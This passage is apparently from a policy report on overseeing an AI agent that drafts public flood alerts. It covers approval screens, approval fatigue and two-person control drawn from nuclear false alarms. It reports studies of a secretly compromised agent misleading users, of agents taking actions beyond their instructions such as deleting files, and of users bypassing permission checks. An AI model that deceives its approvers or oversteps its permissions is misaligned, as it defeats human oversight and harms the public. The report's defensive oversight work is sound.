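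The alert might also be right about the flood but give dangerous advice, such as sending people toward a closed bridge. A template reduces the number of words the agent can get wrong, but the agent still has to fill in the names of roads and places. Aljumaily and colleagues found that most of the harm that remained with their strictest enforcement point in place was of this kind, where an agent used a permitted tool to write something false. More checks on the request's format could not reduce this harm. The researchers rated the severity of a false document at only three out of ten, but a false message is the worst likely outcome for an alerting agent.

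Permissions also don't prevent missed alerts. An agent that overlooks a rising river breaks no rule in the policy, because every rule limits what it may send. The county would need a separate safeguard, such as an alarm that notifies the duty officer whenever the gauge passes 24 feet, whatever the agent does.

### What researchers have tested

Researchers have tested parts of this design, but none of the studies described here used alerting software. Millstone compared agents with and without an external enforcement point, using four models and mock versions of two business programs, Jira and ServiceNow. The tests did not cover controls on changing live data, lasting human approvals, or limits on rates and totals, all of which the flood policy depends on.

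Wu and colleagues tested execution grants for financial transfers. Their software gave the expected result in all 34 fixed cases and in 15 further checks. In each of 100 trials, 32 requests tried to use the same grant at once, and exactly one succeeded. This is good evidence that software can enforce single use, even when several agents or repeated attempts compete. The tests do not show that the right alert would get the grant, and Wu and colleagues say they have not made the software ready for real use.

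The other evidence is more preliminary. Shajari tested rejecting outdated approvals only in simulated trading. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández built a working prototype that proves a request satisfies a policy without revealing private details, but it does not yet tie the proof to current conditions, such as the state of the river.

Counties could test this arrangement in the closed copy of IPAWS that they already use for monthly practice alerts. Fort Bend County and FEMA agreed that origination software should handle separate certificates for the live and practice systems. If the enforcement point held only the practice certificate, testers could give the agent forged emails and faulty gauge data. Even if the agent mistook the test for a real flood and tried to evacuate the whole county, it could not sign a live alert.

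## Confirmation screens: what the approver sees and why approval becomes automatic

Under the imaginary county's policy, the flood agent cannot send an alert until the duty officer approves it. The software can guarantee that the alert sent is the one the officer approved, but not that the officer read it. Studies of hospital software, security warnings and AI agents suggest that people often approve without reading, and that the design of the screen affects whether they read.

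### Slips, mistaken beliefs and mode errors

A prompt that says only "Are you sure?" can catch a slip, but it gives the approver no information that would correct a mistaken belief like the Hawaii officer's.

A mode error occurs when someone acts in the live system while believing it is the practice system, or the reverse. Because the mistaken belief is about the software, the software can show that it is wrong. FEMA's monthly practice alerts create regular opportunities for this error.

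Hospitals have a similar problem when a doctor orders a drug or test in the wrong patient's record. *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* (Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomized trial with 4,028 providers and 901,776 ordering sessions. One group saw the patient's name, gender and age and had to click once to continue. Another had to type the patient's initials, gender and age, and a third had no extra check. An error was defined as an order that a provider withdrew and soon placed again for a different patient. Compared with no check, the click reduced the odds of this error by 16 percent and typing by 40 percent.

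### Habituation and automation bias

Habituation is the loss of attention that comes from seeing the same thing repeatedly. In *Harder to Ignore?*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues had people respond to the same pop-up box over and over, then changed a line of its text. With an ordinary box, the share of people who responded to the change after many repetitions was about a third of the share after few.

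Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019), in *Replication*, ran a similar experiment with 1,236 people, some of whom would lose a cash bonus if they ignored an instruction in the box. The prospect of losing money made people more attentive, and actually losing it had a small further effect that may have been brief. An agency that has just sent a false alert may likewise be careful for a while and then return to its old habits.

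Automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system's output too much and check it too little, can affect someone who has never seen the prompt before. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with help from an AI agent that the researchers had secretly compromised. Only 8.6 percent noticed that the agent was misleading them, although about three-quarters had felt confident they could recognize AI risks. Technical experts did worse in some tasks because they focused on how the agent was working and paid less attention to what it produced. Ordinary mistakes may be easier to notice than deliberate deception, but an agent can present both in the same confident prose.

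People may even believe an agent's report over what is on the screen. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), one study participant believed an agent's log that listed three items added to a restaurant order, although the cart in the browser contained only two. A duty officer could similarly accept an agent's statement that an alert covers both neighborhoods without looking at the map.

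### How people approve agents' actions

The largest body of evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can ask its user for permission before running a command. Anthropic calls the main problem approval fatigue, in which people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving" (*How we built Claude Code auto mode*). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of the prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate does not prove that users are careless.

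In an experiment from the same article, researchers replaced the text of one prompt partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of 1,053 paid testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, the pattern habituation would produce. An automatic check blocked 89 percent of the same commands, so the text usually contained enough information to recognize the danger.

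Anthropic was promoting that automatic check. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than an emergency official would. Habituation cannot fully explain the approvals, because about five in six testers approved the command even early in a session.

Many users turn the prompts off. Anthropic found that 62 percent had bypassed permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for commands that control the computer. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reported that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, and that experienced users do so more often. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports about agents and files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 the agent had automatic approval. Software for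 sending public alerts should not offer automatic approval.

People without a technical background also approve actions they never requested. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond their instructions. Participants who had to approve every action allowed 40 percent of the seven extra actions. They spent about eight seconds on each decision. Some of these actions were probably welcome, such as phoning an airport to confirm a flight, but about a third of these participants let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet.

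Spending longer on a check does not guarantee a better one. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected the agent's output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have revealed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied substantially.

Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes, compared with 3 percent of its requests to run a command. This is a hopeful sign for alerting because an alert is more like a plan, a complete proposal that an official can judge as a whole. But people may reject plans as a matter of taste, so the higher rate does not show that they catch more errors.

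*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A county that has approved a hundred alerts would therefore have only weak evidence that its agent no longer needs checking.

### Improving the screen

#### Making test and live systems look different

*Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* (Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) describes US safety guidance for health records that includes making test and training screens clearly different from live ones. Alerting software should do the same, but color alone may not be enough. In earlier experiments that Busse and colleagues summarize, cues that changed only color or contrast lost their effect with repetition as readily as an ordinary box did.

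Small changes in a warning's appearance can restore some attention. BYU Marriott School of Business's *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018) reports that such changes led people to heed security warnings 20 percent more of the time. However, frequent changes could slow down an official who rarely sends alerts and needs a familiar layout.

Distinct names are probably more useful. After one hospital's newborn unit replaced temporary names such as "Babygirl Jackson" with names based on the mother's, such as "Wendysgirl Jackson", the odds of a wrong-patient order fell by 36 percent, according to Columbia University's *Our Impact*. This was a before-and-after comparison in a single unit, so something else may have contributed. Hawaii's menu had the same weakness as the old names, because its live and test missile templates differed by only one word.

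A separate login for the live system makes the person do something different, but it can backfire if it hinders urgent work. The health record guidance used to recommend letting doctors open only one patient's record at a time. Weatherford and colleagues dropped this advice because studies found it did not reduce errors, and some doctors had worked around it by using colleagues' logins.

The software should base the live or test label on which system will receive the alert, not on the alert's status field.

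#### Showing the message, the map and the number of people

Hospitals have had good results from displaying the patient's photograph in the record. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, which covers about 2.56 million orders, reports significantly fewer wrong-patient errors when a photograph was present, with no extra work for staff. Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, found 40 percent lower odds of an error in a children's hospital system. Both studies were observational, so patients with photographs may have differed in other ways.

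A map could help an official in the same way, because a neighborhood is much easier to recognize on a map than in a list of coordinates. Showing the number of people in the target area would help the official notice when an alert meant for one valley is about to go to a whole county. Los Angeles County's software now warns users about countywide alerts. The screen should also show the full final wording, because an official who sees only a short description can miss a wrong road name.

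Conventional software, not the agent, should produce this display, drawing the map and counting the residents from the finished CAP file. *Never the Number* (Wu, 2026) recommends that a component that can make things up be allowed to influence which action a system proposes, but never which action it executes. The user confirms the proposal in ordinary language before the system acts on it. If the agent supplied the map, the map could show the right area while the CAP file contained the wrong one, and the official could approve the incorrect alert.

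#### Showing the evidence behind the alert

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how much information an approver needs. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of which violated the user's instructions. In one example, the user had allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asked to send an ordinary-looking file that it had built from the raw invoices.

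Each participant used one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the result stated and linked to the evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

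Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts. Organizing those facts around the result seemed to help further, but that difference could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half the requests in this study were unsafe, so an official who rarely sees a bad alert might do worse.

A clear summary can also create false confidence. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a screen that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a study, it helped the 12 participants find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. Those who missed an error felt more certain that the agent was right. An alert screen should therefore show original evidence, such as the gauge reading and the fire captain's exact words, alongside any summary, and state what evidence is missing.

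General warnings about AI are a poor substitute for something the approver can check. Li and colleagues found that security warnings often increased people's trust in the agent, because people took them as a sign of openness. The effective warnings interrupted the task and gave people something they could check quickly.

#### Typing instead of clicking

Typing worked much better than clicking in the hospital trial, and it also holds up better under repetition. In the pop-up experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, people who had to interact with the changed text noticed it just as often after many repetitions as after few. Busse and colleagues note that earlier research favored swiping the cursor across the text, because people became faster at swiping with practice but not at typing. A few seconds of typing would matter less for public alerts, because officials send them rarely.

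Typing "SEND" to approve each alert could become as automatic as clicking a button. The approver could instead have to type the name of the place in danger before seeing the agent's map, and the software would then compare the two. This would help if the agent had chosen the wrong neighborhood, but it would not have stopped the Hawaii officer, who believed the whole state was in danger and would have typed its name.

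#### Asking only about consequential actions

If an agent asked the duty officer to approve every gauge reading, the officer would be in the habit of clicking yes by the time it proposed an evacuation. The county can let the agent read data and save drafts without approval, and show the confirmation screen only for alerts. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who works in a similar way, letting Claude Code handle his own coding without approval prompts but reviewing what it does when the work affects other teams.

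But fewer prompts do not necessarily make people more careful. In a second group in Yan's study, a model automatically approved eight safe actions and left the participant to decide on the other ten, seven of which went beyond the user's instructions. Participants approved 46 percent of those seven, slightly more than the group that had to decide on every action. The session lasted only about 11 minutes, so fatigue may not have had time to build up in either group.

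Participants in a third group wrote their own rules for when the agent should act, ask or refuse. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67 percent of the out-of-scope actions that the agent asked about. An agency that requires approval for a category of alerts should still decide whether the agent should be able to send them at all.

The timing of the question matters too. According to *When Should Users Check?* (2025), agents usually finish the whole task before users inspect the result. An alerting agent could ask a question before it finishes, such as which side of the river the captain meant, so that the official answers before seeing a completed map that might influence the answer.

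#### Planting test cases

The dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment was a planted test. Approving it did nothing, but the person's response showed whether they were paying attention. A county could do the same by occasionally giving the duty officer an alert with an obvious mistake, such as a target area on the wrong side of the river, and revealing the test immediately afterwards.

Planted cases are a good way to measure attention, but the evidence that they improve it is weaker. In Li and colleagues' study, more than 90 percent of the participants who recognized the risks said they would be more cautious in future, but people do not always act on such intentions. Losing money had only a brief effect in Busse and colleagues' experiment, which suggests that a county would have to repeat the tests.

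These tests could cause a missed alert if an officer mistook a real emergency for a test. The county should therefore plant mistakes in the alert rather than invent emergencies. An officer should reject and correct a wrong map whether or not someone planted the error. Test alerts should go only to the practice system and never appear while staff are handling a real flood.

### Two screens for the same alert

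Suppose the fire captain radios at 2:05 a.m. that the river is about to top the east levee. The agent misreads the transcript and prepares an evacuation alert for the west bank. The target area covers three square miles and 3,900 residents, and it is inside the mapped flood zone, so it passes all the limits in the county's policy. The duty officer could see either of these screens:

| Part of the screen | Poor version | Good version |
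|---|---|---|
| Heading | "Confirm action" | "LIVE ALERT: phones, radio and television" |
| Alert | "Evacuation alert for the affected area" | The full message, a map of the target area, and "West bank, 3,900 residents" |
| Reason | "River levels are critical. Immediate evacuation is recommended." | The captain's words, "everyone below the east levee", with a link to the recording; a four-minute-old gauge reading of 24.6 feet |
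| Missing evidence | Not shown | "Road closures last checked 50 minutes ago" |
| Response | "Are you sure?" with "Yes" already selected | A box for the name of the area in danger, completed before the map appears; then "Send to 3,900 people", "Correct this alert" or "Write a new alert" |

Everything on the poor screen is consistent with a correct alert, so even an attentive officer could not find the mistake, and neither could a second approver looking at the same screen. On the good screen, the officer types "east bank" and the software displays a warning that the map shows the west bank. If the officer types the wrong name, the captain's words beside the map give the officer another chance to notice the mistake.

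The good screen follows the four principles behind Hossain and colleagues' best design: repeat the original request, show the exact action, state its overall result, and link each claim to evidence. It would still fail if the captain had named the wrong levee. To catch that error, the officer would need to check a second gauge or call someone else at the scene.

FEMA may be able to set minimum standards for these screens. *Software Certification Program* (Hagood, 2024) describes a planned program to test and certify alert origination software, partly to reduce inaccurate alerts. The program could require a label that reliably shows whether an alert is live or a test, and a map drawn from the outgoing file.

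### How much time confirmation takes

A more demanding screen would slow down real warnings, but the delays measured in hospitals are short. Typing the patient's details took 6.6 seconds in Adelman and colleagues' trial. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) reported that it initially took 6.2 seconds in another hospital project, or 4.0 for staff who were more familiar with it. Near misses fell by 35 percent. Staff said that the request often made them notice they had the wrong patient before they typed anything.

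Short delays can take up a lot of time when people face them constantly. In five New York emergency departments, a mandatory 2.5-second pause reduced wrong-patient orders from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000. But preventing each error took 1.5 hours of doctors' time, according to the medical publisher NEJM. A county that sends a few alerts a year would lose almost no staff time, so it should focus on how long each warning can wait.

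In Hossain and colleagues' study, the best screen took 17 seconds longer than the simplest. That would add about 5 percent to the six minutes that Genasys says its system takes to issue an evacuation alert in Los Angeles County. The delay is reasonable for a flood or wildfire warning if the screen prevents serious errors. For an earthquake warning that arrives seven seconds before the shaking, even the simplest screen would take too long.

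Wrongly rejecting a good alert could do more harm than those 17 seconds. People using the best screen approved 103 of 120 legitimate requests, compared with 110 of 120 for the simplest screen. The difference may be due to chance, but a legitimate alert that is rejected may never be sent. The screen should therefore let the officer correct a problem and send the alert immediately, without starting over.

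Faulty software could cause a much longer delay. When the emergency department project tested its typing requirement, some orders went through without the check. If a doctor misidentified a patient, another fault blocked the doctor from ordering anything for that patient for the rest of the visit. The team fixed both problems. A county should look for similar faults in the practice system and make sure that misspelling a street name cannot lock the duty officer out.

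## Two-person control in nuclear command

Even a well-designed confirmation screen leaves one official to catch every mistake. For decades, the US military has required a second person for work on nuclear weapons. The government has also declassified detailed accounts of false alarms in its missile warning system. The two-person rule and these accounts are both useful for public alerting, partly because checks other than the two-person rule exposed the false alarms.

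### Two conflicting aims

Nuclear weapons must always work when the president orders their use and must never work otherwise. The Congressional Research Service cites a Pentagon handbook that requires a single command system to meet both aims. The aims conflict because any added lock could fail when a genuine order arrives, and shortcuts make unauthorized use easier.

To meet the first aim, the government maintains many ways of getting an order through. The command system must keep operating during and after an attack, and by some estimates it consists of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). For the second aim, the military relies on what the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) calls "use control", a combination of weapon design, procedures and security. These measures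 allow authorized use and "prevent or delay" any other use. A delay helps because it gives guards time to respond.

### Locks, keys and codes

The simplest control is the two-person rule. With few exceptions, at least two authorized people must be present whenever anyone works on a nuclear weapon. Under the Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept for Nuclear Explosive Operations*, both must also understand the task and be in a position to detect a wrong or unauthorized step. By that standard, a county official who saw only a one-line summary of an alert could not serve as its second approver.

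A Department of Defense directive bars anyone with access to "Sigma 14" information from two-person teams that could give them access to a nuclear weapon. Sigma 14 information concerns ways of defeating a weapon's safeguards. A county could similarly prohibit the person who maintains its alerting software, and could change an agent's permissions, from approving the agent's alerts.

The Titan II, a Cold War missile, had a physical version of the two-person rule. Two officers had to turn two keys at the same time to launch it, and the switches were too far apart for one person to reach both (Wellerstein, 2018, *Two-man rule*). This setup was harder to get around than a second password, which an officer in a hurry could borrow from a colleague.

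Two officers could still agree to do something wrong. According to U.S. Air Force doctrine, code locks called permissive action links prevent anyone from arming or firing a weapon without an authorized code. If only higher commanders have the code, the officers beside the weapon cannot use it on their own, even if both believe that a war has started. The enforcement point in the county's flood policy similarly keeps the signing key away from the agent.

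Finally, officers authenticate the order itself. The president carries a card of codes that identify him to the Pentagon, which sends the order to the forces as a coded message. Before acting on the message, crews compare its codes with ones they already hold.

### Genuine orders and wise orders

The second person in this system confirms that an order is genuine but has no say in whether it is wise. The president has sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons, and military advisers must pass on and carry out the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). The 2020 edition adds that neither those advisers nor Congress has to agree. Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control* (2020) traces this power to federal statutes and the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. Officers may still refuse an unlawful order.

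A second approver who followed the missile crews' procedure would check only that an alert came from an authorized person and had the right form. Hawaii's false missile alert would have passed that check. The second approver the FCC recommended after that alert has to judge whether the threat is real, which is harder.

### A false alert with the right code word, 1971

In 1971 the United States sent a false public alert that passed authentication. The National Warning Center in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, tested the Emergency Broadcast System, the forerunner of EAS, every Saturday. On February 20 an operator put in the tape for a real emergency instead of the test tape. Teletype machines at stations across the country printed an order in the president's name to stop normal broadcasting, authenticated by the code word "hatefulness" (Blakemore 2017, *For 40 Minutes in 1971, It Seemed the End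 Was Near*).

Each station had a sealed envelope with two code words for every day, one to confirm an alert and the other to confirm its end. A witness at a Chicago television station, writing for the Goethe-Institut, described opening the envelope with shaking hands and finding that the code word in the message, "hatefulness", matched. The match proved that the message had come from the warning center, but not that anyone there had meant to send it.

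Authentication then made the mistake harder to correct. The center's staff could not find the code word for ending the alert, and their first six attempts to cancel it failed. The correct word, "impish", reached stations more than 40 minutes after the alert. Requiring a code for cancellations was reasonable, because an enemy could otherwise have called off a real warning, but the staff needed to have the code within reach.

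Some stations broadcast the alert and went off the air, and others noticed it only after it was canceled. At least one station, WTIC radio, independently verified that the alert was a mistake and did not switch to emergency programming, according to the WTIC Alumni Site. This protected WTIC's listeners, but the rest of the country had to wait for the sender to correct the alert.

Officials told the center to move the tape for real emergencies, which had been kept beside the test tape, to a desk drawer five feet from the transmitter (Hoffbeck, 2020). This made it harder to pick up the wrong tape by accident. The FCC also authorized the news agencies AP and UPI to verify emergency messages with government officials, which could catch a false alert even if it carried the right code.

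### Simulated missiles on a live display, 1979

The military's missile warning system has a stronger safeguard than a code word because it compares two kinds of evidence. Satellites first detect the heat of a missile's motor, and ground radars then detect the missile itself (Hart and Goldwater, 1980, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*). A false signal is unlikely to appear in both because they depend on different physical effects. The ShakeAlert stations that shared a communications fault lacked this independence.

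The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which the United States and Canada run together, combines these data. In 1979 it sent its analysis to the Pentagon, a backup center in Maryland, and the Strategic Air Command, which controlled U.S. bombers and land-based missiles. All three also received data directly from the satellites and some of the radars.

On November 9, 1979, NORAD's displays showed a massive Soviet missile attack. NORAD had been testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulated data reached the live display. Press reports said that someone had loaded the wrong tape, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported that four months of investigation had failed to reproduce the fault, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused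 it.

Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, but the president was not aboard. Officers at the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command noticed problems within 60 seconds, according to a memo by Defense Secretary Harold Brown attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles from submarines, but working radars detected none. The satellites were also working normally and had detected no launches.

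Brown wrote that officials took less than six minutes to conclude that the warning was false. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from when the test data appeared to when NORAD assessed that there was no attack. Either way, independent data exposed the error much faster than anyone could have traced its cause.

Brown told President Jimmy Carter that the outcome was reassuring because no nuclear forces had increased their readiness. But the political scientist Scott Sagan argued, according to the National Security Archive's summary, that officials might have reacted more dangerously if the alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or serious political tension. People would have been more willing to believe the warning, even though the independent data would have been the same.

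After the false alarm, the military prohibited connecting the test computer to the live system without advance warning. NORAD then built a separate test site for $16 million so that testing no longer involved the live system, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). A separate site is safer because it protects the live system even if someone forgets the rule. FEMA's closed copy of IPAWS gives alert originators the same kind of protection.

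### A faulty chip, 1980

NORAD continuously sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These test messages had the same format as a warning of a real attack, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In 1980 a faulty computer chip that cost less than 50 cents began replacing some of the zeros with twos. On May 28 the Strategic Air Command's display briefly showed 2,020 incoming missiles, and the backup center's display showed 9,000. Officers dismissed these numbers, but the fault returned on June 3 and lasted longer.

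*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs the events of June 3 from declassified records. The sources disagree about some details, so the times below are approximate.

| Eastern time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:25 a.m. | Strategic Air Command's display shows two missiles from submarines, then 200 |
| 2:27 | The command sends bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
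| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected an attack |
| 2:29 | The crews receive an order to shut down their engines but stay aboard |
| 2:31 | The command's display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 2:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 missiles from submarines |
| 2:39 | A Pentagon duty officer calls a conference of the command posts |
| 2:40 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
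| 2:49 | The duty officer brings in more senior officials |
| 2:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 2:54 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 2:58 | Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

Within about three minutes, NORAD reported that its sensors had detected nothing, but the response lasted another 30 minutes. According to Hart and Goldwater, all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and the numbers differed between command posts.

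The senators wrote that the duty officer brought in senior officials at 2:49 to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig considers this explanation too generous. He sees no good reason for either conference and suggests that officers followed their checklists when they should have trusted the evidence that nothing was happening. A checklist option to report that the display was untrustworthy might have helped.

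On June 6 NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false missile warnings reappeared. The Strategic Air Command again sent its crews to their aircraft. NORAD formally ruled out an attack after about three and a half minutes. The Strategic Air Command took 17 minutes to end its alert, even though its officers had known for three days that the system could produce false warnings.

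Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system had worked, because people recognized the false data and prevented anything irrevocable. Podvig concluded that having a person in the loop guarantees very little. The record supports both views. Officers had several reversible steps available, such as starting engines, and never came close to an irreversible one. But they were slow to stop responding to the warning, even with good evidence that it was false.

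The senators also worried about the opposite error, that if false data appeared just before a real attack, officers might still be looking for the fault when the real warning arrived. A county that had just traced a false flood warning to a bad gauge could make the same mistake if the river then rose.

As part of the repairs, NORAD gave its line-checking messages a different format from real warnings and installed a display of what it was sending to the other command posts, which its staff previously couldn't see. In most circumstances, the Strategic Air Command's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's warning with direct sensor data before alerting the crews. GAO also reported that NORAD's commander now released all outgoing warnings. Los Angeles County needed a similar check on what its software sent out during the Kenneth Fire.

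### Stanislav Petrov's judgment, 1983

On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the system's command center. The Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, as the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* notes, so relations with the United States were very tense.

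The system eventually reported five missiles. Petrov had learned in training that an American attack would involve hundreds, and he had no confirmation from radar, so he told his commanders that the alarm was false. No second approver corrected him or the computer. He decided within minutes, though he later recalled that 23 minutes passed before he could be sure.

The popular claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war probably overstates what one officer could decide. The computer sent its alarm up the chain of command automatically, and at least three levels above him would have assessed it. Soviet plans at the time also called for waiting for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before retaliating. The PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020) also questions the popular story. Nobody knows what the commanders would have done if Petrov had endorsed the warning, so his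 report may still have mattered a great deal.

Petrov's reasoning would be difficult to reproduce with a confirmation prompt. He needed to know what a real attack should look like and be willing to contradict the computer. A county could give its duty officer some of that knowledge by listing the usual signs of a failing levee, such as falling water upstream of the breach and emergency calls from the streets below, so that the officer can compare them with the agent's alert.

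### AI and the decision to launch

US policy is to keep a "human in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use. The encyclopedia article *Nuclear command and control* quotes a statement of this policy that also reaffirms a commitment the United States made with Britain and France. Under Section 1638 of the defense act for fiscal year 2025, AI must not undermine the safeguards on nuclear weapons, the authentication of orders, or the principle that people carry out the president's decisions.

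In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement included no way to verify this. It was also narrower than the American policy, because it addressed the decision to use the weapons but did not mention the information leaders would rely on.

Podvig argues that much of the danger lies in this information. In 1980, officers gave great weight to a display of random numbers even though they had direct sensor data. They might have found an AI system's polished assessment even harder to dismiss. Phoning NORAD might not have helped if nobody there knew how the AI had reached its conclusion.

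A county would have the same problem if it allowed only people to send alerts but let an agent provide all their information. An official could make the final decision freely and still have no way to discover that the agent had misread a gauge. The Pentagon is replacing many parts of its nuclear command system, so the American policy's reference to "informing" decisions could matter more as new software enters the warning system.

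### What a county could borrow

The most useful thing a county could copy is the direct line from the sensors to each command post. In the flood, the second approver should be able to open the gauge reading and the fire captain's recording without going through the agent, which would reduce the risk of a shared-cause error. (The next section estimates how much a second approver helps when the two can share errors, and whether an AI model could do the job.)

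The county could also prepare to act while it checks the threat, as the Strategic Air Command did when it started engines without launching bombers. It could open a shelter, send buses toward the levee and show both approvers the finished alert. These steps would save time if the levee failed and waste fairly little if it held. But someone should be responsible for calling them off, because the 1980 alarms continued long after officers had good evidence that they were false.

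The military's response to doubt about a launch order is much less suitable for public alerts. If a missile crew cannot authenticate an order, or one officer refuses to turn a key, the crew does not launch. That default is sensible when a mistake could start a nuclear war. A county that applied the same rule during a flood could leave people below a failing levee without a warning because the second approver had not answered the phone.

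A county therefore needs a rule for when the second approver is absent or disagrees. For a fast-moving flood, the rule could let the duty officer send a limited evacuation alert alone after a short, fixed wait. For a statewide missile warning, two people should normally have to agree, since a false alert would frighten far more people and a watch center can keep two officers on duty. (A later section compares the cost of waiting with the cost of a false alert.)

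The duty officer's exception should not apply to an AI agent. If the second approver does not answer, the agent should keep trying to reach an official and have the alert ready to send. Otherwise, it could gain the power to warn the public on its own just when communications are failing and its information is least reliable.

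## How much protection a second approver adds, human or AI

### What the law requires

US law requires FEMA to address whether one person can issue a public alert alone, but it does not itself require a second approver. In December 2019, nearly two years after Hawaii's false missile alert, Congress gave FEMA one year to develop minimum requirements for the state, tribal and local governments that use IPAWS. The US Code's *Integrated public alert and warning system* (2020) lists what the requirements must cover, including procedures and technology that either let one "individual" start an alert alone or prevent it, whether or not that person has authorization.

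Under this wording, FEMA could require two officials for every alert, require them only for the largest ones, or set rules for one official to send alerts alone. The law does not mention AI. If FEMA did require two individuals, an official and an AI agent would probably not qualify, because "individual" ordinarily means a person.

FEMA missed the deadline by years. According to Witmer's *Integrated Public Alert & Warning System (IPAWS) Program Status*, the work first received funding in mid-2022. In January 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that FEMA "has taken steps to develop" the requirements, annual recertification of alerting authorities, and a certification program for their software.

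FEMA leaves approval of alerts to each alerting authority. It does not approve their text or restrict when an authority may send one, though it will review an authority's plans on request. *Best Practices for Alerting Authorities using Wireless Emergency Alerts* advises authorities to set up procedures against inadvertent or unauthorized alerts. FEMA's course for alert originators does recommend a second person for one task, checking any automatic translation, and that person should speak the language.

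FEMA has the legal means to make a second approver a condition of access to IPAWS and to have alerting software enforce it. By statute, FEMA must check that the software meets its requirements, and developers must give FEMA each new version before any government uses it. New agreements with alerting authorities must also comply with those requirements, starting 60 days after FEMA issues them. Hagood's outline of the planned software certification program does not mention a second approver.

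Much as Senator Schatz had proposed, Congress moved primary authority to send missile warnings from the states to the federal government, effective April 2020. The Secretary of Homeland Security could delegate it to a state only after reporting to Congress that federal warnings were not feasible or not in the national security interest. FEMA must also report to Congress within 15 days when a state, tribal or local official sends a false alert through IPAWS. This requirement includes alerts sent only to phones, which the FCC's reporting rule for broadcasters does not always cover.

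Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act requires two human checks for a different kind of decision, acting on a remote biometric identification, such as when software matches a face in a crowd to a watchlist. An organization may not act on a match until it has been "separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons" with suitable competence, training and authority. EU or national law can waive the rule as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum, so many of the most likely users could be exempt. The rule was due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed it to December 2, 2027.

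Under the European rule, the software's match does not count as one of the two verifications. If the same rule applied to alerts, an agent could propose an evacuation, but two officials would still have to confirm it. The Act does not extend the rule to alerts. Even for AI that prioritizes emergency calls, which the Act classifies as high-risk, it does not require two people to confirm the results.

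### A calculation with two approvers

The benefit of a second approver depends on how often both approvers make the same mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that one approver passes 10 percent of bad alerts, meaning alerts that should not go out, and blocks 2 percent of good ones.

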